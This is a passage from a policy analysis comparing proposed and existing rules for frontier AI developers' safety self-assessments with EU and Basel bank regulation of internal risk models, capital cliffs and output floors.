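The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep self-assessment and have outsiders judge it. The bill was introduced and referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Large developers would have duties much like those California imposes, plus a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier.

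The federal verifier would check whether a developer followed its framework, as an Illinois auditor does, and also whether the framework was good enough. The bill's test is whether safeguards are adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it recommended corrective action, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge that response. A negative opinion would not automatically block a release, although the Commerce Department could write rules making corrective action mandatory in some circumstances.

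If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

EU banking law puts the burden on the bank, which has to justify keeping an internal model that no longer meets the conditions. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the restriction on a developer would expire by default, leaving the developer free to operate.

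The bill gives its main legal benefit to the verifier. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The verifier would also hold the licence that the department could revoke. A developer would hold no permission that could be revoked. If its verifier lost its licence, the developer would only have to find another one.

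The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, wants a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of rules, according to his office (2026). An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June, but the July bill sets no end date. If the bill's verification system worked badly, states could not replace it with their own, and Congress would have to act.

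Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September but had not published its text. The bill would create a duty of care for developers, let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and override state AI laws. The dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

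Federal officials can use consumer-protection law to check developers' safety claims. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

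The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need an AI statute. Deception is easiest to prove against a company that has made specific promises and broken them. It would be harder to prove against a developer that promised little, even if its model were more dangerous.

### Who decides that a model has changed

An evaluation describes a model as it was on the day of the test. The developer may then train it further, connect it to new tools or give it more computing time per question. Kwon and Casper find that in California, New York and the EU, the developer largely decides when such changes mean the old result no longer holds.

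SB 53 and the RAISE Act require each framework to describe how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The EU code is more specific and requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools. But the duty to reassess depends on whether the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier safety case.

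Kwon and Casper worry mainly about gradual change. Suppose a developer treats a 10-point rise on a hazard test as material. Five updates that each add three points will raise the score by 15, but none will trigger a reassessment if the developer compares each version only with the one before. The quarterly summaries in the two states would eventually give the developer an occasion to report the change, but not to report the test results themselves.

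The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because no public release alerts outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper proposes a common format for risk reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, with a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would make reports easier to compare, but the developer would still decide whether a model met that threshold.

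Banks have less freedom to change their own models. Article 143 of the EU's capital requirements regulation requires a supervisor's prior permission for a material change to a bank's rating system. A 2014 EU regulation defined "material", so banks could not decide for themselves what counted. Among other tests, a change was material if it cut risk-weighted assets for the loans concerned by at least 15%. The regulation also barred banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. Banks must still apply for permission under the ECB's faster procedure of October 2026.

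The bank rule governs changes to how a bank measures risk, so the closest comparison is with a change to a developer's safety framework, where the two sets of rules differ more. In California, a developer may raise its own danger threshold and then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. A bank would have to ask its supervisor before making a comparable change to its rating system.

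The case for the lighter rule is practical. Banks revise their rating systems occasionally, while a developer may modify a model every day, so requiring prior approval of each change would stop the work. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. Developers would not need prior approval, but the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model. The department would have 180 days to define which changes to a model or a framework are significant.

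### No standardised approach to fall back on

A bank that loses permission to use an internal model falls back on the standardised approach, and can work out at once how much capital it now needs. AI developers have no agreed fallback. None of these laws lists the safeguards a model would need if an official concluded that its developer's tests were worthless.

The 10^26 threshold is the closest thing to a standardised measure, but it determines only which developers the law covers. It is also a poor guide to danger, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues. The paper's example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. A California bill of that year used the same threshold and would almost certainly not have covered it. Models can also perform better when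 they have more computing time to answer a question, which a measure of training does not capture. SB 53 counts the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this answers only part of the objection.

Legislators could write a standardised approach. They might require the same filters and security for every model above a certain level of capability, and let a developer use lighter safeguards if its own evaluations justified them. Developers would then hold a right much like a bank's, and withdrawing it would return them to the default safeguards. However, any such rule needs an agreed measure of capability and could soon be out of date.

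King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives this as a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act. The bill would license organisations to judge each framework, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so the methods could change with the technology. But these verifiers may not agree with one another, because each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, subject to federal minimum requirements. Banks disagreed in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise even though they shared a formula, and verifiers would have no formula for weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

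Officials find it hard to reject a developer's assessment because they have no fallback. They have to accept a revised version, find an outside evaluator able to test the model, or restrict the model's use. This difficulty exists from the start, so it is not yet entrenchment, but it could become entrenchment if customers came to rely on a model that officials could only leave alone or shut down.

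### The case for supervising developers like banks

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal for models that developers use internally, would supply some of the missing numbers. Its premise is that AI governance has two of the weaknesses that bank regulation had before 2008. Finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time can miss dangers building up across the industry. The proposal would send warnings about dangerous capabilities and security failures through a government clearinghouse to groups that can respond. It would also set three buffers, based on the computing power at risk, the hours spent on red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and a score for how robustly the model follows its intended goals. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, much as higher risk-weighted assets increase the capital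 a bank must hold.

Automatic triggers have an advantage, because officials would not have to win an argument with a developer during an emergency. The proposed measures are less convincing. Red-teaming hours measure effort, and a developer could accumulate them on easy tests. A robustness score would need a reliable test of a model's goals. If developers supplied the inputs used to calculate the buffers, they would have the same incentive as banks to underestimate their risks.

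Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow a different idea from finance, that the law should cover companies rather than their individual products. American law often does this in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. An AI developer would come under supervision if, say, its yearly spending on AI research exceeded a set amount. Officials would no longer have to settle whether computing used on failed training runs counts towards a model's total, or whether a model that another AI system helped to design inherits that system's legal status. They could also examine risks that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems.

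They also argue that because nobody yet agrees on which properties make a model dangerous, the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out. By their count, only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so close attention to each is feasible. Existing laws have adopted part of the idea. SB 53 combines its computing threshold with a revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act sets its tiers by revenue and AI spending, though both still require a developer to have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

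Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the supervised companies would have to do. Bank-style access would help officials notice a careless or self-serving assessment, but it would not give them a better measurement to replace it. Bank supervisors can check many estimates against actual defaults, whereas AI catastrophes on the scale these laws define would provide far fewer cases to learn from.

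## The jump in requirements when a permission ends

When a bank loses permission to use an internal model, its required capital rises suddenly, usually by a large amount. This capital cliff is the easiest of the four proposed mechanisms to quantify, because the rules produce a capital requirement both with and without the permission.

### The cliff in numbers

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, part of its rulebook, includes an imaginary bank with RWA of 76 under its own models and 140 under the standardised approaches. Nearly all of the difference comes from two classes of lending, where the models cut RWA from 80 to 45 and from 32 to 5. Trading models reduce RWA by another 2. The bank has no models for the remaining 24, which is the same under both approaches.

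Suppose the bank has capital of 10. With its models, its capital ratio is 10 ÷ 76, or 13.2%. Without them, the same loans and capital give a ratio of 10 ÷ 140, or 7.1%, which is below the 8% minimum.

To get back to its old ratio, the bank needs extra capital of

10 × (140 ÷ 76 − 1) = 8.4.

The part in brackets is the jump as a share of the bank's existing capital, which is 84% here. It depends only on how far apart the two totals of risk-weighted assets (RWA) are. The bank would need only 1.2 in extra capital to reach the 8% minimum, but the rules add buffers on top of that, and any loss would take a bank at exactly 8% below the minimum.

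### Why supervisors hesitate

The bank could sell new shares. If it sold them at book value, the new investors would own 46% of the bank, and they would probably demand a discount because the bank had just lost its supervisor's trust. It could instead lend less, but to restore its old ratio without new capital, it would have to cut its standardised RWA from 140 to 76. If it cut only company loans with a 100% weight, it would have to shed loans worth 64.

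Both remedies take months. Meanwhile, depositors and bondholders can see that the bank's ratio has fallen from 13.2% to 7.1%, and those without insurance have good reason to withdraw their money. A supervisor who revokes a permission in order to make a bank safer could therefore cause it to fail.

This risk is greatest at weak banks. With capital of 20, the example bank's capital ratio would fall from 26.3% to 14.3%, and the bank could carry on as before. With capital of 7, the ratio would fall from 9.2% to 5.0%. Yet a supervisor has most reason to distrust a model when unexpected losses are already reducing the bank's capital. A bank in that position may doubt that the supervisor would carry out a threat to revoke its permission, so the threat gives it little reason to fix the model.

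The solvency condition in the EU's ordinary rule on reversion guards against the same danger.

The evidence on lending is less alarming. Arnal and Lannoo find no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending by euro-area banks. They also cite European Banking Authority monitoring, which found that the full Basel reform would leave the sector as a whole only slightly short of capital. But these findings concern the general level of requirements, which banks had years to prepare for, so they are weak evidence about how one bank would cope if its requirement rose by 84% overnight.

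### What happened when supervisors approved or corrected models

CYBG, the owner of Clydesdale Bank and Yorkshire Bank, won permission from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority in 2018 to use IRB models for mortgages and business loans. According to GlobalCapital's *CYBG's IRB boost shows how UK big banks benefit*, this cut its RWA by about £4.5 billion for mortgages and about £800 million for business loans. Its ratio of highest-quality capital (mainly common shares and retained profits) to RWA rose from about 11.4% to about 15.3%.

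If the regulator had withdrawn the permission the next day, CYBG's capital ratio would have returned to 11.4%, the level at which it had been operating. But the bank announced that it could now "target segments of the lending market" where its higher capital requirement had made it hard to compete. Once it had made those loans, losing the permission would have left its ratio below 11.4%.

Correcting a model can also lower a bank's capital ratios. GlobalCapital's *Permanent TSB takes hit from model tweak* reports that the Irish bank disclosed a large fall in its ratios caused by an ECB review of internal models.

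That review was the ECB's largest supervisory project. It ran from 2016 to 2021 and, according to Arnal and Lannoo, produced more than 5,000 findings. It added about €275 billion to banks' RWA, roughly 12% of the RWA from the models it covered, and lowered their ratio of highest-quality capital to RWA by about 0.7 percentage points. A bank at 13.2% would have fallen to about 12.5%, a drop most banks could absorb without an emergency share issue.

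The jump in requirements does not stop supervisors from acting against models, but it could explain why they have a model repaired when they might otherwise revoke the permission. The review also fits a simpler explanation, that repairs fixed most of the problem and left no good reason to revoke.

In December 2026, a senior official at the ACPR, France's bank supervisor, argued that the repairs had already dealt with the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Arnal and Lannoo reply that material variation remained even after such an intensive review, and that banks therefore also need a limit on the total.

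### How the output floor shrinks the cliff

That limit is the output floor, under which a bank must use the higher of two figures:

RWA = max(modelled RWA, 72.5% × standardised RWA).

For the example bank, 72.5% of 140 is 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5 instead of 76. If it then lost all its models, its RWA would rise by 38.5, compared with 64 without the floor. With the floor, losing all its models can never raise any bank's RWA by more than 38% (1 ÷ 0.725 − 1).

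When a bank loses a single permission, the floor can remove almost all of the jump in requirements. If the example bank lost only the model that lets one class of lending count as 5 instead of 32, its RWA would rise by 1.5 with the floor, compared with 27 without it.

Under the Committee's timetable, the floor was to start at 50% in 2023 and reach 72.5% in 2028. The EU is two years behind. The table applies the EU's percentages to the example bank, which still has capital of 10.

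| Year | Floor | RWA the bank must use | Capital ratio | Rise in RWA if it lost all its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 76 | 13.2% | 84% |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 13.0% | 82% |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 11.9% | 67% |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 11.0% | 54% |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 10.2% | 43% |
| 2030 onwards | 72.5% | 101.5 | 9.9% | 38% |

The 2025 floor of 70 has no effect on this bank and the 2026 floor of 77 barely binds, so most of the reduction in the cliff is still to come. During the phase-in, the Basel Committee also lets supervisors limit the increase caused by the floor to 25% of a bank's modelled RWA. This would cap the example bank at 95 until the limit expired, when its RWA would rise to 101.5.

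The floor reduces the jump by making the bank find part of the capital in advance, while it still has its models. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the increase in EU banks' risk-weighted assets at about €500 billion by 2033, an average rise of 8%. At the minimum capital ratio, also 8%, that requires about €40 billion of capital.

The floor also gives an indirect measure of how common large cliffs are. It binds only when a bank's modelled RWA are less than 72.5% of the standardised figure. Without a floor, such a bank's RWA would rise by more than 38% if it lost every model. *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* reports a Basel Committee estimate, made when the floor was due to be complete by 2027, that the floor would become the binding constraint for 41% of the European banks sampled. At least two in five of those banks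 therefore faced a cliff of that size. In the Americas the share was only 6%. US law already limited how far models could lower a bank's requirement.

### Where the cliff comes from

The jump in requirements makes permission to use internal models hard to withdraw only if the modelled requirement is well below the standardised one and the bank has used up the difference. The 41% estimate suggests that the first condition held at many European banks.

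Suppose the example bank starts on the standardised approach, with RWA of 140, capital of 18.4 and a ratio of 13.2%. It then gets permission to use its models, its RWA fall to 76, and its ratio rises to 24.2%. If the supervisor withdrew the permission that week, the bank would return to 13.2%. The jump in RWA would be just as large, but the bank would have the capital to cover it.

Over the next few years the bank pays 8.4 to its shareholders in dividends and share buybacks, which returns its ratio to 13.2% on RWA of 76. If the supervisor now withdraws the permission, the ratio falls to 7.1%. In the terms used earlier, the cost of withdrawal was low when the permission was granted, C(0), and rose as the bank paid out the freed capital. The bank did nothing improper, since lower requirements are meant to free capital for other uses.

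The capital that a model frees is therefore the extra capital the bank will need if it loses the model, which is 8.4 in the example. A regulator could keep the jump small by never letting modelled RWA fall below, say, 90% of the standardised figure. The bank would then have RWA of 126 and would need only 1.8 more capital if it lost its models. But the models would also have saved it only 1.8, so it would have much less reason to build them.

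So it is hard to blame the jump entirely on regulators who failed to watch the gap. A right that saves a bank a lot of capital will produce a large gap even if everyone can see it. But regulators could have controlled how quickly banks spent the savings. They might, for example, have required a bank to keep the freed capital for five years, until its model had a record of accurate predictions. Basel II's temporary floors of 90% and 80% briefly delayed some of the savings in this way.

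Supervisors still benefit from seeing the gap between modelled and standardised requirements. Under the output floor, banks that use models must also calculate a standardised total, so supervisors can track the difference from year to year. A widening gap may reflect safer lending, overly optimistic estimates or both.

If a bank's model produces a lower capital requirement than the standard approach because the bank really is safer, ending the permission would force it to hold capital it doesn't need, and the supervisor has no reason to do so. The jump in requirements makes the permission hard to withdraw only where the supervisor distrusts the model and the bank has already spent the savings. Arnal and Lannoo think some banks had come to treat those savings as permanent, and that much of the industry's complaint about the output floor is less about lending than about losing them.

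### Whether a long transition would remove it

A supervisor could announce that a permission will end in several years and raise the requirement in steps. If the example bank retained enough profit to increase its capital by 8% a year, and its assets did not grow, its capital would rise from 10 to 18.4 in about eight years. It could then lose permission to use all its models and still have a capital ratio of 13.2%, without selling new shares. To keep that ratio with the full output floor in force, it would need capital of 13.4, which it could reach in less than four years. The EU is phasing in its output floor over five years, from 50% to 72.5%.

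In theory, a long transition removes most of the sudden jump in requirements. It suits a general reform, in which regulators decide that a whole class of models is unreliable and banks face no particular emergency. It is much less useful when a supervisor discovers that one bank's model is badly wrong, because the bank would hold less capital than the supervisor thinks safe for eight years, and a recession could begin early in that period.

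A long transition also gives banks time to campaign against its end. In a 2026 consultation on the competitiveness of EU banks, the European Commission asked whether to prolong the floor's temporary reliefs or make them permanent, and whether to change the 72.5% figure itself. The European Banking Federation, the industry's main lobby, supported prolonging the reliefs. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the law already allows some of them to run until the end of 2036, four years longer than planned. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that making the reliefs permanent would cut banks' requirements by 2033 more than any other option for reform.

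The EU has not yet decided whether to make the reliefs permanent, and the floor is still rising on schedule. If it reaches 72.5% in 2030 with the reliefs on their way out, the transition will have worked. If legislators make the reliefs permanent, the long timetable will have replaced one hard decision by a supervisor with a decade of lobbying, in which banks have more reason to persist than their opponents do.

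International rules allow a country to withdraw permission for internal models completely. The Basel Committee states that a country that offers only the standardised approaches still complies with its framework.

### What an AI developer would lose

If an official rejects an AI developer's safety assessment, the developer could face a deployment cliff, losing permission to offer a model and the revenue that depends on it. The rejection cannot trigger a capital cliff, because AI developers hold no capital against the risks of their models.

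How far requirements jump depends on what the official can do. The European Commission's powers to restrict models and fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ["EU threatens AI providers with model recall"], a German news report). The Commission has started with its mildest tool. Its first formal step, on 24 August, was to send developers requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

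The state laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on penalties, which can be far smaller than the revenue a developer would lose in a halt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.6 million an hour, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's plans to sell shares to the public. The largest penalty in the Illinois law, $3 million for a repeated violation, equals less than half an hour of that revenue.

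The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover is much heavier, but it equals only eleven days of revenue for a company with steady sales. It equals fewer days of revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the Commission calculates the fine on the previous year's turnover. A worldwide halt of more than eleven days would cost more than the fine.

A fine also leaves the developer free to keep selling the model, so there is no deployment cliff where fines are the only sanction. The developer may change its behaviour to avoid another fine, but its customers keep access, and the official who imposes the fine need not worry about hospitals or software companies that depend on the model.

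### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to switch off its newest models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and given a small group of organisations access to Mythos 5, a more powerful version. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

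The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Stocktwits, a financial news site, reports that Anthropic announced it had to turn the models off for everyone to comply. Fortune (2026) reports that the order reached the company at 5:21 pm and that the models were offline that night.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and already known, and called the order a misunderstanding. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the government had lifted the controls by 1 July. Anthropic began gradually restoring Fable 5, and Mythos 5 was again available to US organisations.

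The order overrode Anthropic's judgement that the model was safe enough to release. It did not withdraw a right of self-assessment, because no law had given the company's tests any standing to revoke. The order shows that a country with no federal law on AI safety assessments can still create a deployment cliff by using powers it holds for other purposes.

The likely cost did not deter the government, which is evidence against the idea that officials will be reluctant to halt a leading model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the few days it had been on general sale, and the company's other models stayed online. An order a year later, against a model built into thousands of products, would have been a much better test.

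Investors do not seem to have treated the episode as a disaster. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected delays mainly because Anthropic would have to disclose that the government could switch off its top product at short notice. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. In the prospectus, it warns that government actions could cause lost revenue and disruption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

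### Whether the developer's cliff is steeper than the bank's

The jump is arguably harder for an AI developer to meet than for a bank. A bank that loses its models can keep every loan it has made if it finds enough capital. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, but if the European Commission recalled one of its models, that money would not entitle it to keep selling the model in the EU. It would have to satisfy the Commission that the model was safe, and the two sides have no agreed method for settling that.

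The cash would, however, help Anthropic survive a temporary halt. If a 45-day provisional suspension under the FRONTIER Act covered every model Anthropic sells, it would cost about $8.2 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate, or 6% of the company's cash. An indefinite halt would be harder to survive, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about twelve years of revenue at that rate, and depends on continued growth to meet its obligations.

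The opposing argument is that a developer usually has other models to sell. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a day, $60 million of it from its newest model. If an official suspends that model and two-thirds of its customers switch to the previous one at half the price, the developer recovers $20 million a day and loses $40 million, which is painful but much less than it would lose if all its sales stopped.

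The developer can fall back on the older model only if officials still trust the tests behind it. A developer that loses one model is like a bank that loses permission for one portfolio. But if officials conclude that the developer's whole method of testing is unsound, they have the same reason to doubt every model it has released, and the loss could approach the full $100 million.

A permission becomes hard to withdraw when withdrawing it would create problems for the regulator, so even a very large loss to the developer need not deter an official. When a bank fails, its depositors and the state may lose money, whereas customers of a suspended AI model can often move to a competitor within days. Ending the permission would therefore hurt the developer badly but do fairly little harm to the public. The exception is a flaw that several developers share, such as a common way around their safeguards,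 because customers would then have no safe competitor to move to.

Officials could make the jump in requirements smaller, as the output floor does for banks. If a model's tests looked doubtful and the law set default safeguards, as suggested earlier, officials could require those safeguards instead of shutting the model down. They could also block new customers before cutting off existing ones. These steps would be too slow for a model that is already helping people build weapons.

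The best time to act is before release, when no customer depends on the model and the cost of refusal is close to C(0). An AI official may have only weeks to watch a gap widen, while a bank supervisor can have years. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in one quarter, so an official who waited three months for better evidence could have been interrupting nearly 50% more business.

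## Investment in models, data and staff

Banks spend years and tens of millions of dollars building the models that lower their capital requirements. This spending might make permission to use the models harder to withdraw, since a bank that loses permission stands to lose much of what it paid for. Trading models are a hard case for this idea because many of the large banks that have built and refined them since the 1990s are now giving up the right to use them to calculate capital requirements.

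### What a bank has to build

A bank that wants to use the IRB approach for mortgages needs records of which past borrowers defaulted and how much it lost on them. It also needs a rating system that sorts borrowers into grades, and staff independent of the modellers to check the predictions against what happened. It must use the ratings in its own business, for example to approve loans and set limits. This "use test" stops a bank from keeping one set of ratings for its supervisor and another for its loan officers.

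A new bank cannot simply buy all this. According to *Barriers to entry and expansion* (2015), a working paper from the UK's competition authority, the CMA, a British bank had to show at least three years' use of advanced risk models before it could get permission to calculate capital with its own models. It also needed two to five years of lending data for each type of loan. Small banks complained that the high fixed costs kept them on the standardised approach, which put them at a disadvantage. For every £100 lent on a mortgage at 70–80% of the property's value, they needed about £2.80 of capital, while a bank with its own model needed about £1. Established banks therefore have a second reason to value their models, because rivals find them hard to copy.

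The most detailed official cost figures are American. Before the United States adopted Basel II, regulators asked banks what the advanced approaches would cost them. The answers appear in *Regulatory Impact Analysis for Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Nineteen banks expected to spend an average of $42 million each, or $791 million in total, mostly on systems and software. Seven estimated their recurring costs, which averaged $2.4 million a year for extra staff and maintenance.

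Ten banks also estimated what share of the money they would have spent anyway to improve their risk management, and the average was 45%. These forecasts came from a small group before the rules took effect, and standards have since become more demanding. But if the 45% is roughly right, nearly half of the investment would keep its value after a bank lost its permission.

### Sunk costs, switching costs and jobs

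Suppose a bank has spent €40 million on a model that costs €5 million a year to run. The bank should keep the model if it saves €8 million a year and drop it if the saving falls to €3 million. The €40 million should not affect the decision because it is a sunk cost, which the bank cannot recover either way.

Sunk costs do affect which banks have models. A bank without a model would still have to spend the €40 million, which adds €4 million a year if spread over ten years without interest. The model would be worthwhile only if it saved the bank more than €9 million a year. If the saving is €8 million a year, banks that already have models keep using them, but no other banks apply.

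A switching cost is what the bank would have to spend to move from its own models to the standardised approach. It might need to build standardised calculations, rewrite its reports and change how it prices loans. Unlike a sunk cost, the bank can still avoid this spending, so a rational bank takes it into account. The output floor has made switching cheaper, because banks with models must now calculate the standardised figures as well, and so have already done much of the work. *Fewer rules, higher expectations*, a survey of nine firms by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes this double calculation as an added burden on banks.

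Modellers, consultants and data vendors may lose work when a bank gives up a model, even if the bank is better off. They could argue for keeping it, and managers who do not understand the model may find it hard to disagree.

Switching costs and the interests of staff and suppliers could make a right of self-assessment harder to withdraw. Both can grow as the models spread through a bank, and both give people a reason to resist withdrawal. As with a bank's other losses, this matters only if the resistance reaches the regulator.

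Sunk costs could make a right of self-assessment harder to withdraw if officials felt obliged to protect spending they had encouraged. This can be rational, because if a regulator persuades banks to invest for years and then cancels the permission, they may be less willing to invest the next time it asks.

### The retreat from trading models

The Basel Committee's revised market-risk rules, known as the fundamental review of the trading book (FRTB), require banks to seek approval for their trading models again, desk by desk. When the Committee first consulted on the rules in 2012, most banks with models planned to keep using them for the same share of their trading.

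Banks later became less willing to use internal models. ISDA, the derivatives industry's main trade association, and the consultancy EY interviewed 26 banks for *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024). Many planned to move entirely to the standardised approach. The rest expected to use models for only 15–40% of their trading books, compared with an average of 85% under the old rules. The trade publication Risk.net reported from the same research, in *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*, that at least ten banks worldwide would apply to use internal models. In another article, *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction*, Risk.net could identify only four.

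The latest official figures are from Britain, where thirteen firms have permission to use models under the current rules. New model rules start in January 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Cost benefit analysis* (2026), published in June, assumes that only one to three firms will use models under the new rules unless the PRA changes them. The accompanying consultation paper, *CP9/26* (2026), calls the number of firms planning to do so "surprisingly small".

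Banks gave ISDA several reasons, and 18 of the 26 cited the extra capital they must hold for risks with too few observed prices. A risk normally counts as suitable for modelling only if it has at least 24 verifiable prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 prices in total. Two banks with identical positions can therefore face different capital requirements if one has access to better price data.

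Thirteen banks pointed to a test that compares the daily profits and losses implied by the model with those of the trading desk. Under the Basel standard, a desk that fails the test moves automatically to the standardised approach. Banks complained that a well-hedged desk could fail over trivial differences, because its profits and losses are so small. A bank could therefore pay for a model and soon lose the right to use it. The capital cliff makes supervisors reluctant to withdraw permission, and in this case it also made banks reluctant to apply.

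The output floor can also mean that a trading model gives no capital benefit to a bank that does a lot of lending. If the bank's lending models already bring its total risk-weighted assets (RWA) below the floor, a trading model cannot reduce its capital requirement any further.

The PRA estimates that using internal models for market risk would save the median British firm with a model today about £19 million a year, if the floor does not constrain it. Under the new standardised approach, the firm would need about £2.1 billion of capital for market risk. Limited data suggest that models would reduce this by a third, or £700 million, and the PRA assumes that the firm would then hold £455 million less capital. Replacing equity that costs 12.5% a year with debt that costs about 4.1% after tax would save £38 million a year. The PRA halves this because investors demand a higher return from a bank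 with less capital.

The bank must pay for the model out of that £19 million saving. The PRA had no data on running costs, so it assumed they would take up 80–90% of the saving, leaving a net gain of £1.9–3.8 million a year. That estimate rests on an assumed cost, so it doesn't prove that models barely pay for themselves. The banks' own decisions are better evidence, and most banks have concluded that the models aren't worth the trouble.

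### Whether the retreat is a fair test

Decades of investment in trading models have not been enough to entrench banks' right to use them to calculate capital requirements. Many banks are giving up the permission because it now saves them less capital. They will not lose the whole investment, since most told ISDA that they would keep using models to manage their trading risks.

One objection is that the old models did not meet the new standards, so banks had to decide whether to pay again rather than whether to keep something they had already paid for. The PRA accepts that the cost of adopting the new models depends on both the stricter standards and the firm's past investment. A bank that recently upgraded its systems will spend less on the change than one with old systems.

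The objection is partly right. Several banks had invested heavily to prepare for the new rules, for example by cleaning up their data and rebuilding their value-at-risk calculations. As regulators delayed the rules and their timetables diverged, banks moved money and staff to other work and concentrated on the standardised approach, so even this spending did not commit them to using models. But the episode cannot show that banks would give up a model that was cheap to keep, and thirteen British firms have kept their models under the old rules.

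Banks also invested heavily in models for lending. Of the nine firms in Grant Thornton's survey, six already used the IRB approach, two more were applying, and only one planned to rely mainly on the standardised approach in the long term. Nine firms is a tiny sample, but the savings help to explain why lending differs from trading. On the CMA's 2015 figures, a bank with £200 billion of mortgages at 70–80% of the property's value would need about £3.6 billion less capital with a model. By the PRA's method, that is worth nearly £100 million a year, about five times the PRA's estimate for trading models. The size of the saving explains banks' choices better than past investment does.

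Regulators have responded to the retreat by making trading models more attractive. The PRA has proposed that no desk should automatically lose its permission for failing the profit-and-loss test during the first three years. It would also lower the 24-price requirement to 16 for less liquid risks, and cap a bank's capital requirement under models at the standardised level. The EU has adopted three-year reliefs from January 2027 that would ease the same two tests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission submits rules easing capital requirements for investment banks*. American regulators proposed permanent changes in March 2026. ISDA estimated that these would cut the capital impact of using models by 59%, according to Bautzer's *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (2026).

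*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks to use internal models. Part of the reason is that temporary savings may not cover the investment required. If a bank must spend £20 million on new systems to save £5 million a year, three years of relief will return only £15 million. In November, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expected even the broader American-style reforms to increase model use only slightly, on a limited number of desks. Once banks have stopped maintaining models for capital purposes, the cost of rebuilding them helps to keep banks on the standardised approach.

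### When investment protects the stricter rule

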